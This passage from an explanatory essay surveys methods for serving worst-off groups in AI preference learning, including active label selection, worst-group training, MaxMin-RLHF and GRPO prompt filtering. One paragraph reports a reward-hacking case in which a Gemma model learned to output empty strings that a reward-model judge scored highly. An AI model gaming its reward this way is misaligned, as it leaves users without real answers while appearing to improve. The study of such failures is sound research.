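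Uncertainty sampling raised the mean by 1.22 points over random selection but barely changed the result for the worst-served tenth of personas. In the other five collections, the mean also rose, by 1.0 to 1.3 points, while the change for the worst-served tenth ranged from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.61. By this measure, the worst-served personas mostly missed the benefit but weren't clearly neglected.

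The result depends on how heavily the error measure penalizes confident mistakes. A prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while a confident wrong prediction has one close to 1. Uncertainty sampling corrects predictions near 0.5 but leaves the confident mistakes in place. Plain accuracy counts every wrong prediction equally, and by that measure uncertainty sampling did help the worst-served tenth in the Africa collection, with a score of 80.45 compared with 77.64 for random selection.

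Ding and colleagues also used real survey answers from OpinionQA, given by 3,130 people in four regions of the United States. For the worst-served tenth, uncertainty sampling scored below random selection in three regions, by 0.2, 1.1 and 1.7 points, and above it by 0.25 in the fourth. Before any answers were revealed, the model's average score was between 42 and 44, whereas giving every option the same probability would have scored between 60 and 67. A model can only score that badly if it is often confidently wrong, which is when uncertainty sampling should fail. Of these results, this comes closest to showing neglect of real people, but the figures seem to come from single runs, and a survey question isn't a comparison between two responses.

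The team then trained the small model with DPO on the mixture of true and predicted answers for four of the persona collections. They tested it on new comparisons for both the same personas and new ones, giving eight results. In seven of them, the worst-served tenth scored slightly lower with uncertainty sampling than with random selection, by at most 0.25 points.

### Finding the errors, and sharing out the questions

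The method that Ding and colleagues propose doesn't rely on the small model to estimate its own errors. Let p be the small model's probability that a person prefers response A, and q the average probability from three larger models that have read the same profile. The method scores a comparison by the squared error it would expect if the larger models were right:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

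The first term on the right measures how far the small model is from the larger ones, and the second is highest when the larger models are themselves unsure. Using only the first term changed the mean score by at most 0.07 points.

Suppose that, of the three earlier comparisons, the larger models agree with the small one about the bug fix and the toasts. For the holiday question, they read that the rater puts family harmony first, and they give A a probability of 0.20.

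| Comparison | p | q | Entropy of p | Reward gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Wedding toast | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Holiday question | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.72 |

The holiday question has the same entropy and reward gap as the bug fix, but the new score ranks it first. But if the larger models had also given A a probability of 0.95, the holiday question would score 0.05 and the score would not reveal the mistake the models share.

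Part of the advantage comes from pairing a weak model with stronger ones. If the larger models' predictions replace the small model's and nobody answers any questions, the worst-served tenth in the Africa collection scores 83.33, compared with 81.81 for random selection with 20% of the true answers. When the larger models' predictions fill in the unlabelled comparisons for every method, the new method's lead over random selection for the worst-served tenth shrinks from 5.7 points to 1.3. The label budget also excludes the cost of running the larger models, which processed about 510 million tokens for the persona experiments.

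The second part of the method decides how to share the questions among people. It chooses the set of questions that maximises

welfare = sum over i of wᵢ · (Uᵢ + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

Here Uᵢ is person i's estimated score as a fraction, wᵢ is a weight that the developer can raise for a chosen group, and ρ controls how much priority low scores get. If ρ is 1 and the weights are equal, the formula maximises the average score. If ρ is lower, improving a low score counts for more. The value of asking person i a question is roughly proportional to

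expected squared error × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The method asks the most valuable question, updates that person's estimated score as though they had answered, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure maximizes estimated welfare for a fixed set of predictions. It may not maximize true welfare, because the estimates may be wrong.

Lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the scores of the worst-served tenth by 0.08 to 0.29 points in the four main persona collections. The better error estimates alone, with ρ at 1, put that group's scores 4.8 to 5.7 points above those under random selection. The model makes the most errors about people with low scores, so a rule that finds errors sends many questions to them even when ρ is 1.

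The scores in these collections are also close together, which limits the effect of the fairness setting. In the Africa collection, the worst-served tenth starts at 77 and the average persona at 82. With ρ at −5, the formula makes a question to the worst-served tenth worth only about a quarter more than an equally useful question to the average persona.

The survey data are more unequal. In the Midwest, the worst-served tenth starts at 24 and the average at 43, so the same setting makes a question to the first group worth about four times as much. Ding and colleagues report survey results for ρ at −5 only when it is combined with double weight for a randomly chosen tenth of people. That combination raised the worst-served tenth by 0.9 to 3.3 points. In one region, this was about as much as the better error estimates had added over random selection. When the method was given the true errors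 in advance, the gain was 16 to 18 points. A fairness setting can evidently make a large difference when people are served very unequally, but it needs good estimates of who is served badly.

Choosing a group to protect in advance can also lower scores for the personas who end up worst served. One test gave double weight to the tenth of personas with the lowest estimated scores at the start, again with ρ at −5. That group's score rose by 3.3 to 3.8 points compared with equal weights and ρ at 1. But other personas got fewer questions, so the score of the tenth that ended up worst served fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

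Two features of the design limit what these experiments can show about neglect. Language models supplied the personas' preferences, so the worst-served tenth in those collections are invented people. Each method also chose all its questions in one batch, from fixed predictions, so neglect could not build up over successive rounds.

### Active methods that ask opposite questions

Active preference learning (APL), which William Muldrew and colleagues introduced in 2024, scored lowest of any selection method in the Africa table. Unlike uncertainty sampling, it selects the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. Such pairs can expose a confident mistake, but most of the small model's confident predictions about the personas were right. Using 20% of the labels on these pairs therefore removed only 5% of the error.

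That comparison is a little unfair to APL, because Ding and colleagues adapted it to choose a single batch, and a pair with a clear winner may be useful for training even when its label corrects no mistake. But APL also did worse than random selection after training. The average score for the Africa personas was 83.68 with APL and 84.07 with random selection.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested APL in the setting it was designed for, where a language model keeps writing new responses as it trains. The version tested first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest reward gap. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels in place of people.

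Random selection had a higher average win rate than APL in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and judge, and a lower one in the other 10. With GPT-5 as the judge, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model beat the version it started from 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after APL. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with APL (181 seconds) as with random selection (9 seconds).

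APL seemed to prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with one of the weaker judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 12 points, compared with 0.4 points for APL. In another harmlessness setting, training reduced Gemma's replies to empty strings while its win rate rose above 70%, because the reward model acting as judge gave them higher scores. Oh et al. suggest that APL may make fragile training runs more stable, but their other results make this doubtful as a general rule. On general instructions, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points on average with APL and gained 1 with random selection, and with a different judge both methods caused large losses in two of the three models. With only three runs per setting, a single collapse could produce averages like these.

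Other active methods have done better, including Asghari and colleagues' method, which uses disagreement among networks. Melikidze and colleagues reported gains in *ActiveUltraFeedback* from rules that favour large predicted gaps, as APL does. So the choice between large and small gaps can't by itself explain why some methods work. The studies also differ in how they estimate the gap, where the responses come from and who labels them.

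BAL-PM, which Luckeciano Melo and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for disagreement within a committee of models and favours prompts unlike those already chosen. In the four main persona collections, it raised the mean by 1.3 to 1.5 points over random selection and the worst-served tenth of people by 0.6 to 1.6 points. But when Ding and colleagues replaced the small Qwen model with Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on two of the collections, BAL-PM did worse than random selection on both measures, while uncertainty sampling weighted by the welfare formula did better on both.

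## Training on the hardest cases and the worst-served groups

Uncertainty sampling has to choose comparisons before anyone answers them. Once people have answered, the learner can concentrate on the comparisons with the highest actual losses. One simple method is to draw each comparison for training with a probability proportional to its current loss. In the example pool, the comparisons about informed refusal make up 15% of the data but get 39% of the draws, and the misrecorded comparisons make up 5% but get 27%.

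Each draw pushes the model with a strength of 1 − p, which gives the errors even more influence than their share of the draws alone would. Weighted by that strength, refusal accounts for 47% of the total push and the errors for 43%.

Sampling in proportion to loss also changes the training target, unless something corrects for the uneven sampling. Multiplying the gradient of ℓ by ℓ gives the gradient of ℓ²/2, so the learner in effect minimises the average squared loss. Squaring increases the penalty for confident mistakes, which draws predictions towards 0.50. The model then understates how much people agree, which is the opposite of the error caused by easiest-first selection. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to the holiday question, the average loss is lowest at a probability of 0.60, but the average squared loss is lowest at 0.54. If the 50 misrecorded comparisons resemble the 800 correct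 ones about friendly tone, the model predicts a probability of 0.76 for the friendlier reply, compared with 0.94 in ordinary training.

### Minimising the worst losses

Another option is to minimise the mean loss of the worst fraction of examples, a quantity that financial analysts call conditional value at risk. This protects groups that nobody has identified. If a group makes up at least a share α of the data, its mean loss can't exceed the mean loss of the worst α, because no set that large does worse. The objective can also take the form

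worst-fraction loss = minimum over η of (η + average of max(ℓ − η, 0) / α)

The best η is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. Examples with losses below η have no effect on training, whereas self-paced learning ignores examples with losses above its threshold.

In the example pool, the worst 20% consists of the 150 refusals and the 50 errors, with a mean loss of (150 × 1.2 + 50 × 2.5) / 200 = 1.525. Refusal supplies 70% of the push, twice its share in plain training. The worst 5% consists of the errors alone, with a mean loss of 2.5, so the learner would train only on false records. A developer who wants to protect small minorities has to choose a small fraction, which makes it easier for errors to crowd out everything else.

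### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, applied a similar objective to systems that retrain on their users' data. Users who get poor service may leave, and the next model then learns less about people like them. For each group, the paper assumes that

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

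The share who stay falls as the group's loss rises. In one example, a system must output a single number for two equally large groups, one wanting −1 and the other +1. A group's loss is the squared distance between the output and the number it wants, and a share e^(−loss) of the group stays. An output of 0 serves both groups equally. But if one group becomes slightly larger, the average moves towards its number, more of its members stay, and its lead grows by about 10% a round at first. The output eventually matches the number that group wants. Drawing training data at random from the remaining users wouldn't prevent this, because the mix of users has changed.

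Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case average loss, meaning the highest average loss under any reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. The distance is the average of (new weight / old weight − 1)². They allow a distance of up to (1/α − 1)², which ensures that no group with a share of at least α has a loss above the worst-case average. If that average also stays low enough in every round, no group's share of users falls below α, although they concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

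The guarantee can be true but too loose to be of much use. Setting α to 0.15, to cover informed refusal, allows any reweighting up to a distance of 32. Keeping only the 50 misrecorded comparisons gives a distance of 19, which is within that limit. The worst-case average is then 2.5, and it comes entirely from errors. The guarantee is therefore only that the loss on refusal is at most 2.5, and that loss is already 1.2. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their bound is loose when a well-served group contains a few very high losses. They leave open whether any method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data.

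Their own experiments went better. In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training served both well at first, but in most runs the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds. With the robust method, it stayed near 80%. They also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, divided into African-American English and Standard American English. In this experiment, 1,000 crowd workers each retyped ten tweets and said whether they would keep using the system. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. These figures come from simulated rounds based on the workers' answers, and the researchers assigned each worker a dialect instead of recruiting people who spoke it.

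### Worst-group training with known groups

If developers know which group each example belongs to, they can average the losses within each group, which dilutes the effect of scattered errors. If they group the example pool by topic, the friendly-tone group, including its 50 errors, has a mean loss of (800 × 0.2 + 50 × 2.5) / 850 = 0.34, while informed refusal has a mean loss of 1.2. Worst-group training therefore concentrates on refusal. Averaging does not protect against errors that cluster in one group, such as a group of raters who all misread the instructions.

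Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical algorithm for this. Every group has a weight, and each training step does the following:

1. Pick a group at random and calculate the loss on one of its examples.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(s × loss), where s is a small constant, and rescale all the weights to add up to one.
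3. Train on the example, multiplying its gradient by the group's new weight.

If the two topic groups start with equal weights, s is 0.5 and the losses stay fixed, informed refusal has 90% of the weight after each group has been picked five times.

Large networks can fit every training example, which brings the training loss close to zero for every group, including those the model will serve badly on new examples. The group weights then have little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group training needed strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They used early stopping or an unusually heavy penalty on large parameters. The table gives the test accuracy of the worst-served group, in per cent.

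| Dataset | Ordinary training, standard settings | Worst-group training, standard settings | Ordinary training, early stopping | Worst-group training, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (whether sentences agree) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Early stopping on its own made ordinary training much worse for the rare groups in both image datasets. The smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds photographed against land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. When a model can't fit every image, minimising the average loss makes it fit small groups like this one badly first. With early stopping, average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower under worst-group training than under ordinary training.

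The model may still do worse on new examples from the smallest groups than their training loss suggests. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. On Waterbirds, with the heavy penalty, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### One reward for everyone, or one for each group

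*MaxMin-RLHF* brought the worst-group idea to preference learning. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. Suppose 80% of raters choose response A with probability 0.9, and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.1. A single reward trained on everyone settles on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This is 0.16 away from the majority's probability and 0.64 away from the minority's. For rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, the paper gives a general bound on the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and those that fit a particular group:

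distance ≥ ε · (1 − group's share) / (4D)

Here ε measures how much the group's preferences stand out from everyone else's, and D is a limit on the size of the features. More data can't reduce this distance. The result rules out a single reward that fits everyone, but a single language model may still find a tolerable compromise between several rewards. MaxMin-RLHF looks for one as follows:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each user to the one that gives that user's choices the highest probability.
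2. Retrain each reward model on its own users, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model's responses the lowest average reward, take a reinforcement learning step to raise that reward, and repeat.

Chakraborty and colleagues showed the problem with pooling by changing the ratio of two simulated groups of users. A single reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the first group had ten times as many users.

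They then measured how often a trained 7-billion-parameter model beat its original version by each group's standards. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60.0% for the second, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% for a single reward trained on the 10:1 data. That comparison overstates MaxMin-RLHF's advantage, because its clustering seems to have used groups of equal size. A single reward trained on equal groups won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF's eight-point gain over that baseline for the second group amounts to about four prompts, because the test had only 50, and GPT-4 acted as both the raters and the judge.

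Later work found that the method struggles when the worst-off group is also small, because each reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the small-scale experiment from the MaxMin paper and found that a minority needed about 20% of the data to approach parity. Their alternative writes each group's reward parameters as

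θ = B · w

The matrix B describes traits that all groups may care about, and training estimates it from everyone's comparisons. The short list w measures how much a particular group cares about each trait. The table gives the average score of the trained model's responses by the minority's standards.

| Minority's share of data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
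|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods scored well below a model trained on the true rewards, which reached 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. In mathematics, sharing helped when the minority was small but not once it reached 15%, perhaps because it then had enough data of its own. The simulated groups were also designed to have some preferences in common, such as concise film reviews and correct answers in mathematics. A minority whose values have little in common with the majority's would benefit less from sharing.

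A method can use group rewards without favouring the worst-off group. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, leaves the sample weights unchanged and scores each response relative to the rewards of its own preference group. Mukherjee and colleagues call MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness between groups, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between such methods and social choice theory as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

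### Applying the rule directly to DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use no separate reward models. They add the group's name or number to the prompt and minimise the highest average DPO loss of any group. Their algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses much as Sagawa's does, with a correction for group size. They prove that after T steps, the worst-group loss is expected to exceed its lowest possible value by an amount at most proportional to 1/√T. The proof requires a convex loss, which a developer can ensure by training only the language model's last layer.

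The simulations varied group size and difficulty separately. When groups differed in size but not in the responses they had compared, giving small groups more weight achieved much of the benefit of worst-group training. When groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, weighting by size had no effect, while worst-group training still lowered the highest group loss. The paper reports no significant advantage for worst-group training when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

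Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a squared loss in place of the DPO loss. Worst-group training lowered the highest loss among the five countries and raised the lowest accuracy. But the training pairs always treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so giving Nigeria more weight did not add minority views to Nigeria's preferred answers.

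### Which group is worst off?

MaxMin-RLHF compares average rewards between groups, but preference comparisons only determine differences in reward within a group. Adding 5 to every reward in one group does not change that group's predicted choices, though it can change which group has the lowest average.

In the Pell Grant example, a max-min rule's choice depends on the baseline it uses. If a chatbot includes the information, high-income users lose 1 unit and low-income users gain 10. A rule that measures from a reply without the information omits it, as the majority would, because including it leaves the high-income group worst off at −1. If the rule instead measures each group's shortfall from the reply that suits it best, omitting the information leaves low-income users 10 units short, while including it leaves high-income users 1 unit short, so the rule includes it.

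Some groups' losses can't reach zero. Suppose the example pool also contains a group of holiday questions on which raters split evenly. That group's loss can't fall below 0.69, so once the refusal loss has also fallen to 0.69, reducing it further doesn't lower the highest loss. The model could stop at a probability of 0.50 for the reply that respects the patient's decision, even though raters agree in preferring it. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a related result for MaxMin-RLHF. In their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal distribution over responses has the highest entropy. Training under this rule may therefore concentrate on a group with only weak preferences between responses.

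Comparing each group with the best result it could achieve avoids this. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a guarantee relative to that best result for every group on a list, including groups that overlap. The guarantee is stated in terms of distortion, which is the average benefit a group would get from its best fixed mix of responses divided by the benefit it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with that mix.

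Their algorithm, GLHF, maintains a mix of responses for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the mixes of all the groups that user belongs to, asks for one comparison, and updates them. With enough users, and if individual choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, each group's distortion is at most

(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

where β says how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. It grows because very consistent choices reveal which response someone prefers but little about how strongly. No algorithm can improve on this limit in the worst case, but GLHF does better when a group's members largely agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite response that the system is allowed to give, the distortion approaches 1.

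Reaching the same margin of error for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as many users in total as for a group that makes up 10%. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a method that gave everyone the same mix. The theory covers one prompt with a fixed list of responses, which is much simpler than a language model writing its own responses.

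GLHF can also use its current state to choose which responses to compare, while still including responses it has stopped favouring. For each comparison, it draws one response from its current mix for that user and the other at random from the rest. The bound on the number of comparisons needed for a given error is then proportional to m − 1 for m responses, instead of m(m − 1)/2. With six responses, this cuts the bound to a third.

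### When nobody has labelled the groups

Clustering can replace group labels in some cases. In the MaxMin experiments, it sorted every user correctly after four rounds, though the users came from just two simulated groups with opposing instructions. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical replies. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training a separate reward model for each cluster still raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The paper calls two of the groups minorities, but all three had 20 raters, so the experiment covers conflicting tastes but not rare ones.

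Fu and colleagues sort users of an emotional-support system by training two language models and assigning each person to the one that better predicts their conversations. The users they had labelled a minority, because they gave few high scores, gave high scores to 44% of emotional responses, such as reassurance, but to only 33% of practical ones, such as suggestions. For the majority, the figures were 94% and 91%. This is some evidence that the minority users share a preference as well as a tendency to give low scores, although poor practical advice could produce the same pattern.

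These methods look for groups of people, but clustering raters wouldn't reveal the problem with informed refusal, because raters agree about it. Sagawa and colleagues could define groups such as waterbirds on land because they already knew that the background misled the network. For informed refusal, somebody would have to notice that the patient's understanding matters and mark the relevant conversations.

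A minority's records can contain errors even when the labels are right. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* keeps the comparisons where a minority disagrees with a general reward model, then gives divergent preferences lower training weights. The lower weights should limit the influence of errors, but they could also weaken the distinctive views that the first step preserves.

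### What the average loses

Worst-group training can sacrifice a large benefit to many people for a small benefit to a few. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this criticism of the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst off, also applies to their approach. Ramesh and colleagues offer a setting that moves their objective part of the way back to the average, but leave open how to choose it.

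The welfare formula for allocating questions can also be made to prioritise badly served people, by lowering ρ. Ding and colleagues prove that if one allocation gives the worst-served person the highest possible score, the formula selects it once ρ is low enough. This priority needn't lower the average score relative to other ways of allocating the same number of labels. With ρ at −5 and double weight for a chosen group, using true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels. Much of that gain came from better estimates of where the AI labels were wrong, which can help everyone.

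A system can avoid some of the conflict by giving different people different replies. Brodkey and colleagues imagine two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses, each getting a benefit of 1 from the preferred response and 0 from the other. Serving everyone the same mix of the two responses gives an average benefit of 0.5, while giving each type its preferred response gives an average of 1. To do this, the system must know which type of user is asking. If a stranger asks the holiday question without mentioning her family, it still has to choose between the answers.

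## When the model generates or judges its own training data

Worst-group training can only reweight existing comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses it learns from, so the kinds of reply it rarely writes have few chances to earn a reward. If it urges treatment in 99 conversations out of 100, training has few replies that accept a patient's informed refusal to reinforce, even when the reward favours them.

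Much current training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that this is true however high the shared reward is.

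Suppose a response earns 1 if it shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and the model shows the behaviour with probability p. *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G responses contains both outcomes:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight responses, this is 99% for a behaviour the model shows half the time, but 7.7% for one it shows 1% of the time.

GRPO partly makes up for this by giving a single success among eight responses an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. But the model still learns the rare behaviour slowly. If training adjusts only the log odds of the behaviour, the average update is about 18 times smaller when the behaviour appears in 1% of responses than when it appears in 50%. Maximising the average reward without group comparison would make it 25 times smaller. So the slow learning comes mainly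 from training on the model's own samples, not from group scoring.

### Discarding prompts and filtering by success rate

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling, a widely used way of handling uninformative prompts. The system discards every prompt whose responses were all right or all wrong, and keeps generating until the batch is full of prompts with both right and wrong responses. Adding this step last, after a series of other changes, raised the system's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

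Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that this rule leaves the objective unchanged, although it seems to abandon the hardest prompts. The discarded groups would have added zero to the update, so replacing them only makes the update larger. Selecting prompts at random would have taught the model no more about the rare behaviour.

One exception is the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which some systems apply to every prompt. According to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), this penalty dominates the update when all the rewards are equal. Discarding those prompts stops the penalty from limiting drift on them, which could matter for a value that the reference model's responses already reflect every time. DAPO doesn't use this penalty.

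Filtering by success rate does change the objective. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) generated 16 responses to each prompt and kept only prompts whose success rate fell within a chosen range. The last column below uses the range that performed best in their experiments, 0.3 to 0.7, which corresponds to 5 to 11 successes out of 16.

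| How often the model shows the behaviour | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 16 | Groups of 16 inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 97.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | 92% |

If the model shows a behaviour 5% of the time, more than half of the groups would be usable, but the band would discard nearly all of them.

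The band helped in mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests rose from 26.3 to 30.1, and a 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 39.6 to 41.8. Bae and colleagues also report gains at all five difficulty levels of one test, so the filter didn't visibly hurt performance on harder problems. Skills probably transfer between mathematics problems, and a problem that starts outside the band can enter it as the model improves. A value with few related prompts would benefit less from this.

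The theoretical case for the band is weaker than it looks. Bae and colleagues argue that a prompt can teach most when the variance of its reward, p(1 − p), is highest, which happens at one half. They measure how much there is to learn by the distance between the starting model and the best model that the drift penalty allows. For strength of penalty β, that distance is

log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β

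With β at 1, the distance is 0.12 for a behaviour at 50% and 0.03 for one at 5%, which is the order the argument depends on. With β at 0.1, the order reverses, with distances of 4.3 and 6.5, so the model has more left to learn about the rare behaviour when the penalty is weak.

Newer methods try to avoid generating responses they will discard. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes a method that becomes more likely to skip a prompt each time a recent group of responses to it receives identical rewards. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate and uses the prediction to drop prompts before the model responds to them. A wrong prediction can then persist, as in uncertainty sampling, because the dropped prompt never gets the responses that would correct it.

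### Prompts the model never solves

A prompt can also fail to teach the model anything throughout training. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, found that a small language model failed all 64 attempts at each of 147 problems in a set of 2,000 mathematics problems. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, the model still failed all eight attempts at more than three quarters of the 147.

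Failing 64 times doesn't mean success is impossible. A response with a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt would be absent from all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Two sets of 64 attempts would give different results on whether it appears about half the time, even if training had changed nothing. This helps to explain a result in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which followed 1,024 mathematics prompts over a short stretch of training. In one set of runs, an average of 120 prompts went from no successes in 64 attempts to at least one, while 116 went the other way. Some of these prompts were probably close to the boundary between solved and unsolved all along.

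Whether a problem is labeled hard also depends on the set-up. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), letting one model write up to four times as much reduced the share of problems labeled hard from 33.1% to 10.6%.

Training on easier problems alongside hard ones can limit a model's progress on the hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 hard problems, with or without 256 easier ones. With the easier problems included, the model improved faster on the hard ones at first, but plateaued at a lower level than when it trained on hard problems alone. They attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving what already earns rewards.

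Outside help works better. Zhu and Han showed their model the opening steps of a stronger model's solution. Given the first quarter of the solution, the model solved 34.0% of the 147 problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 2.2% without hints. They then trained it on 128 of these problems while gradually withdrawing the hints. On 22 new problems of the same kind, it succeeded in 31.8% of attempts, compared with 23.9% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems.

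A hint for a neglected value might be an instruction or an example of the missing reply. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had already found that asking for diverse values made replies expressing traditional values much more common. The hint only has to get the model to write such a reply, and whether the model keeps it then depends on the reward.

### From checkable answers to values

The comparison with mathematics fails at that last step. A program that checks answers will reward a correct solution however rarely the model finds it, but a reward model may misjudge a rare reply. The model in the example pool gives a probability of only 0.30 to the reply that respects an informed refusal. If that model supplied the reward, more exploration would produce more respectful replies, and training would suppress them.

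Exact ties are also less common when the score is graded. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that, in groups of eight responses, 5.8% of pairs tied on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts. But fewer ties don't guarantee a useful signal. Suppose all eight replies to the informed patient urge treatment, and seven score 0.50 while a slightly warmer one scores 0.57. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the warmer reply an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer. The prompt passes DAPO's test, and the model learns to urge treatment more warmly.

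The same scaling can amplify a minority's vote. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers recommendations scored by the share of people who named each item. If one person out of 40 named one suggestion in a group and nobody named the others, that suggestion can get the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. The paper presents this as a worst case, and in one run such scaling made training diverge.

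The most direct evidence about opinions comes from Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers would match the spread of opinion there. Each answer's reward was

reward = 2 × share of people who gave this answer − share of the other samples that gave it

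The last term penalizes the model for repeating itself. But with two samples, both answers always receive the same penalty, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. The penalty therefore cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, leaving only a reward for popularity. After training, at least 90% of the model's answers agreed with one another on 97% of new questions. Its squared error against real opinion rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

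Larger groups of samples reduce the problem but don't solve it. If 60% of people favour the plain answer to the holiday question, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the model will end up giving it 100% of the time with two samples, 80% with four and 73% with eight. For a question with two answers, any view held by less than a quarter of people disappears at every group size. Gao and colleagues' corrected method credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, and it reduced the error to 0.08 with only two samples.

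This result applies to rewards that depend on the other responses. When each response is rewarded independently, subtracting the group average doesn't change the objective, and any collapse onto one answer comes from the reward itself. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* argues that GRPO's scaling favours dominant preferences more generally. But on film recommendations, scoring responses against each preference group's past rewards narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups only slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points.

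### When the model is its own judge

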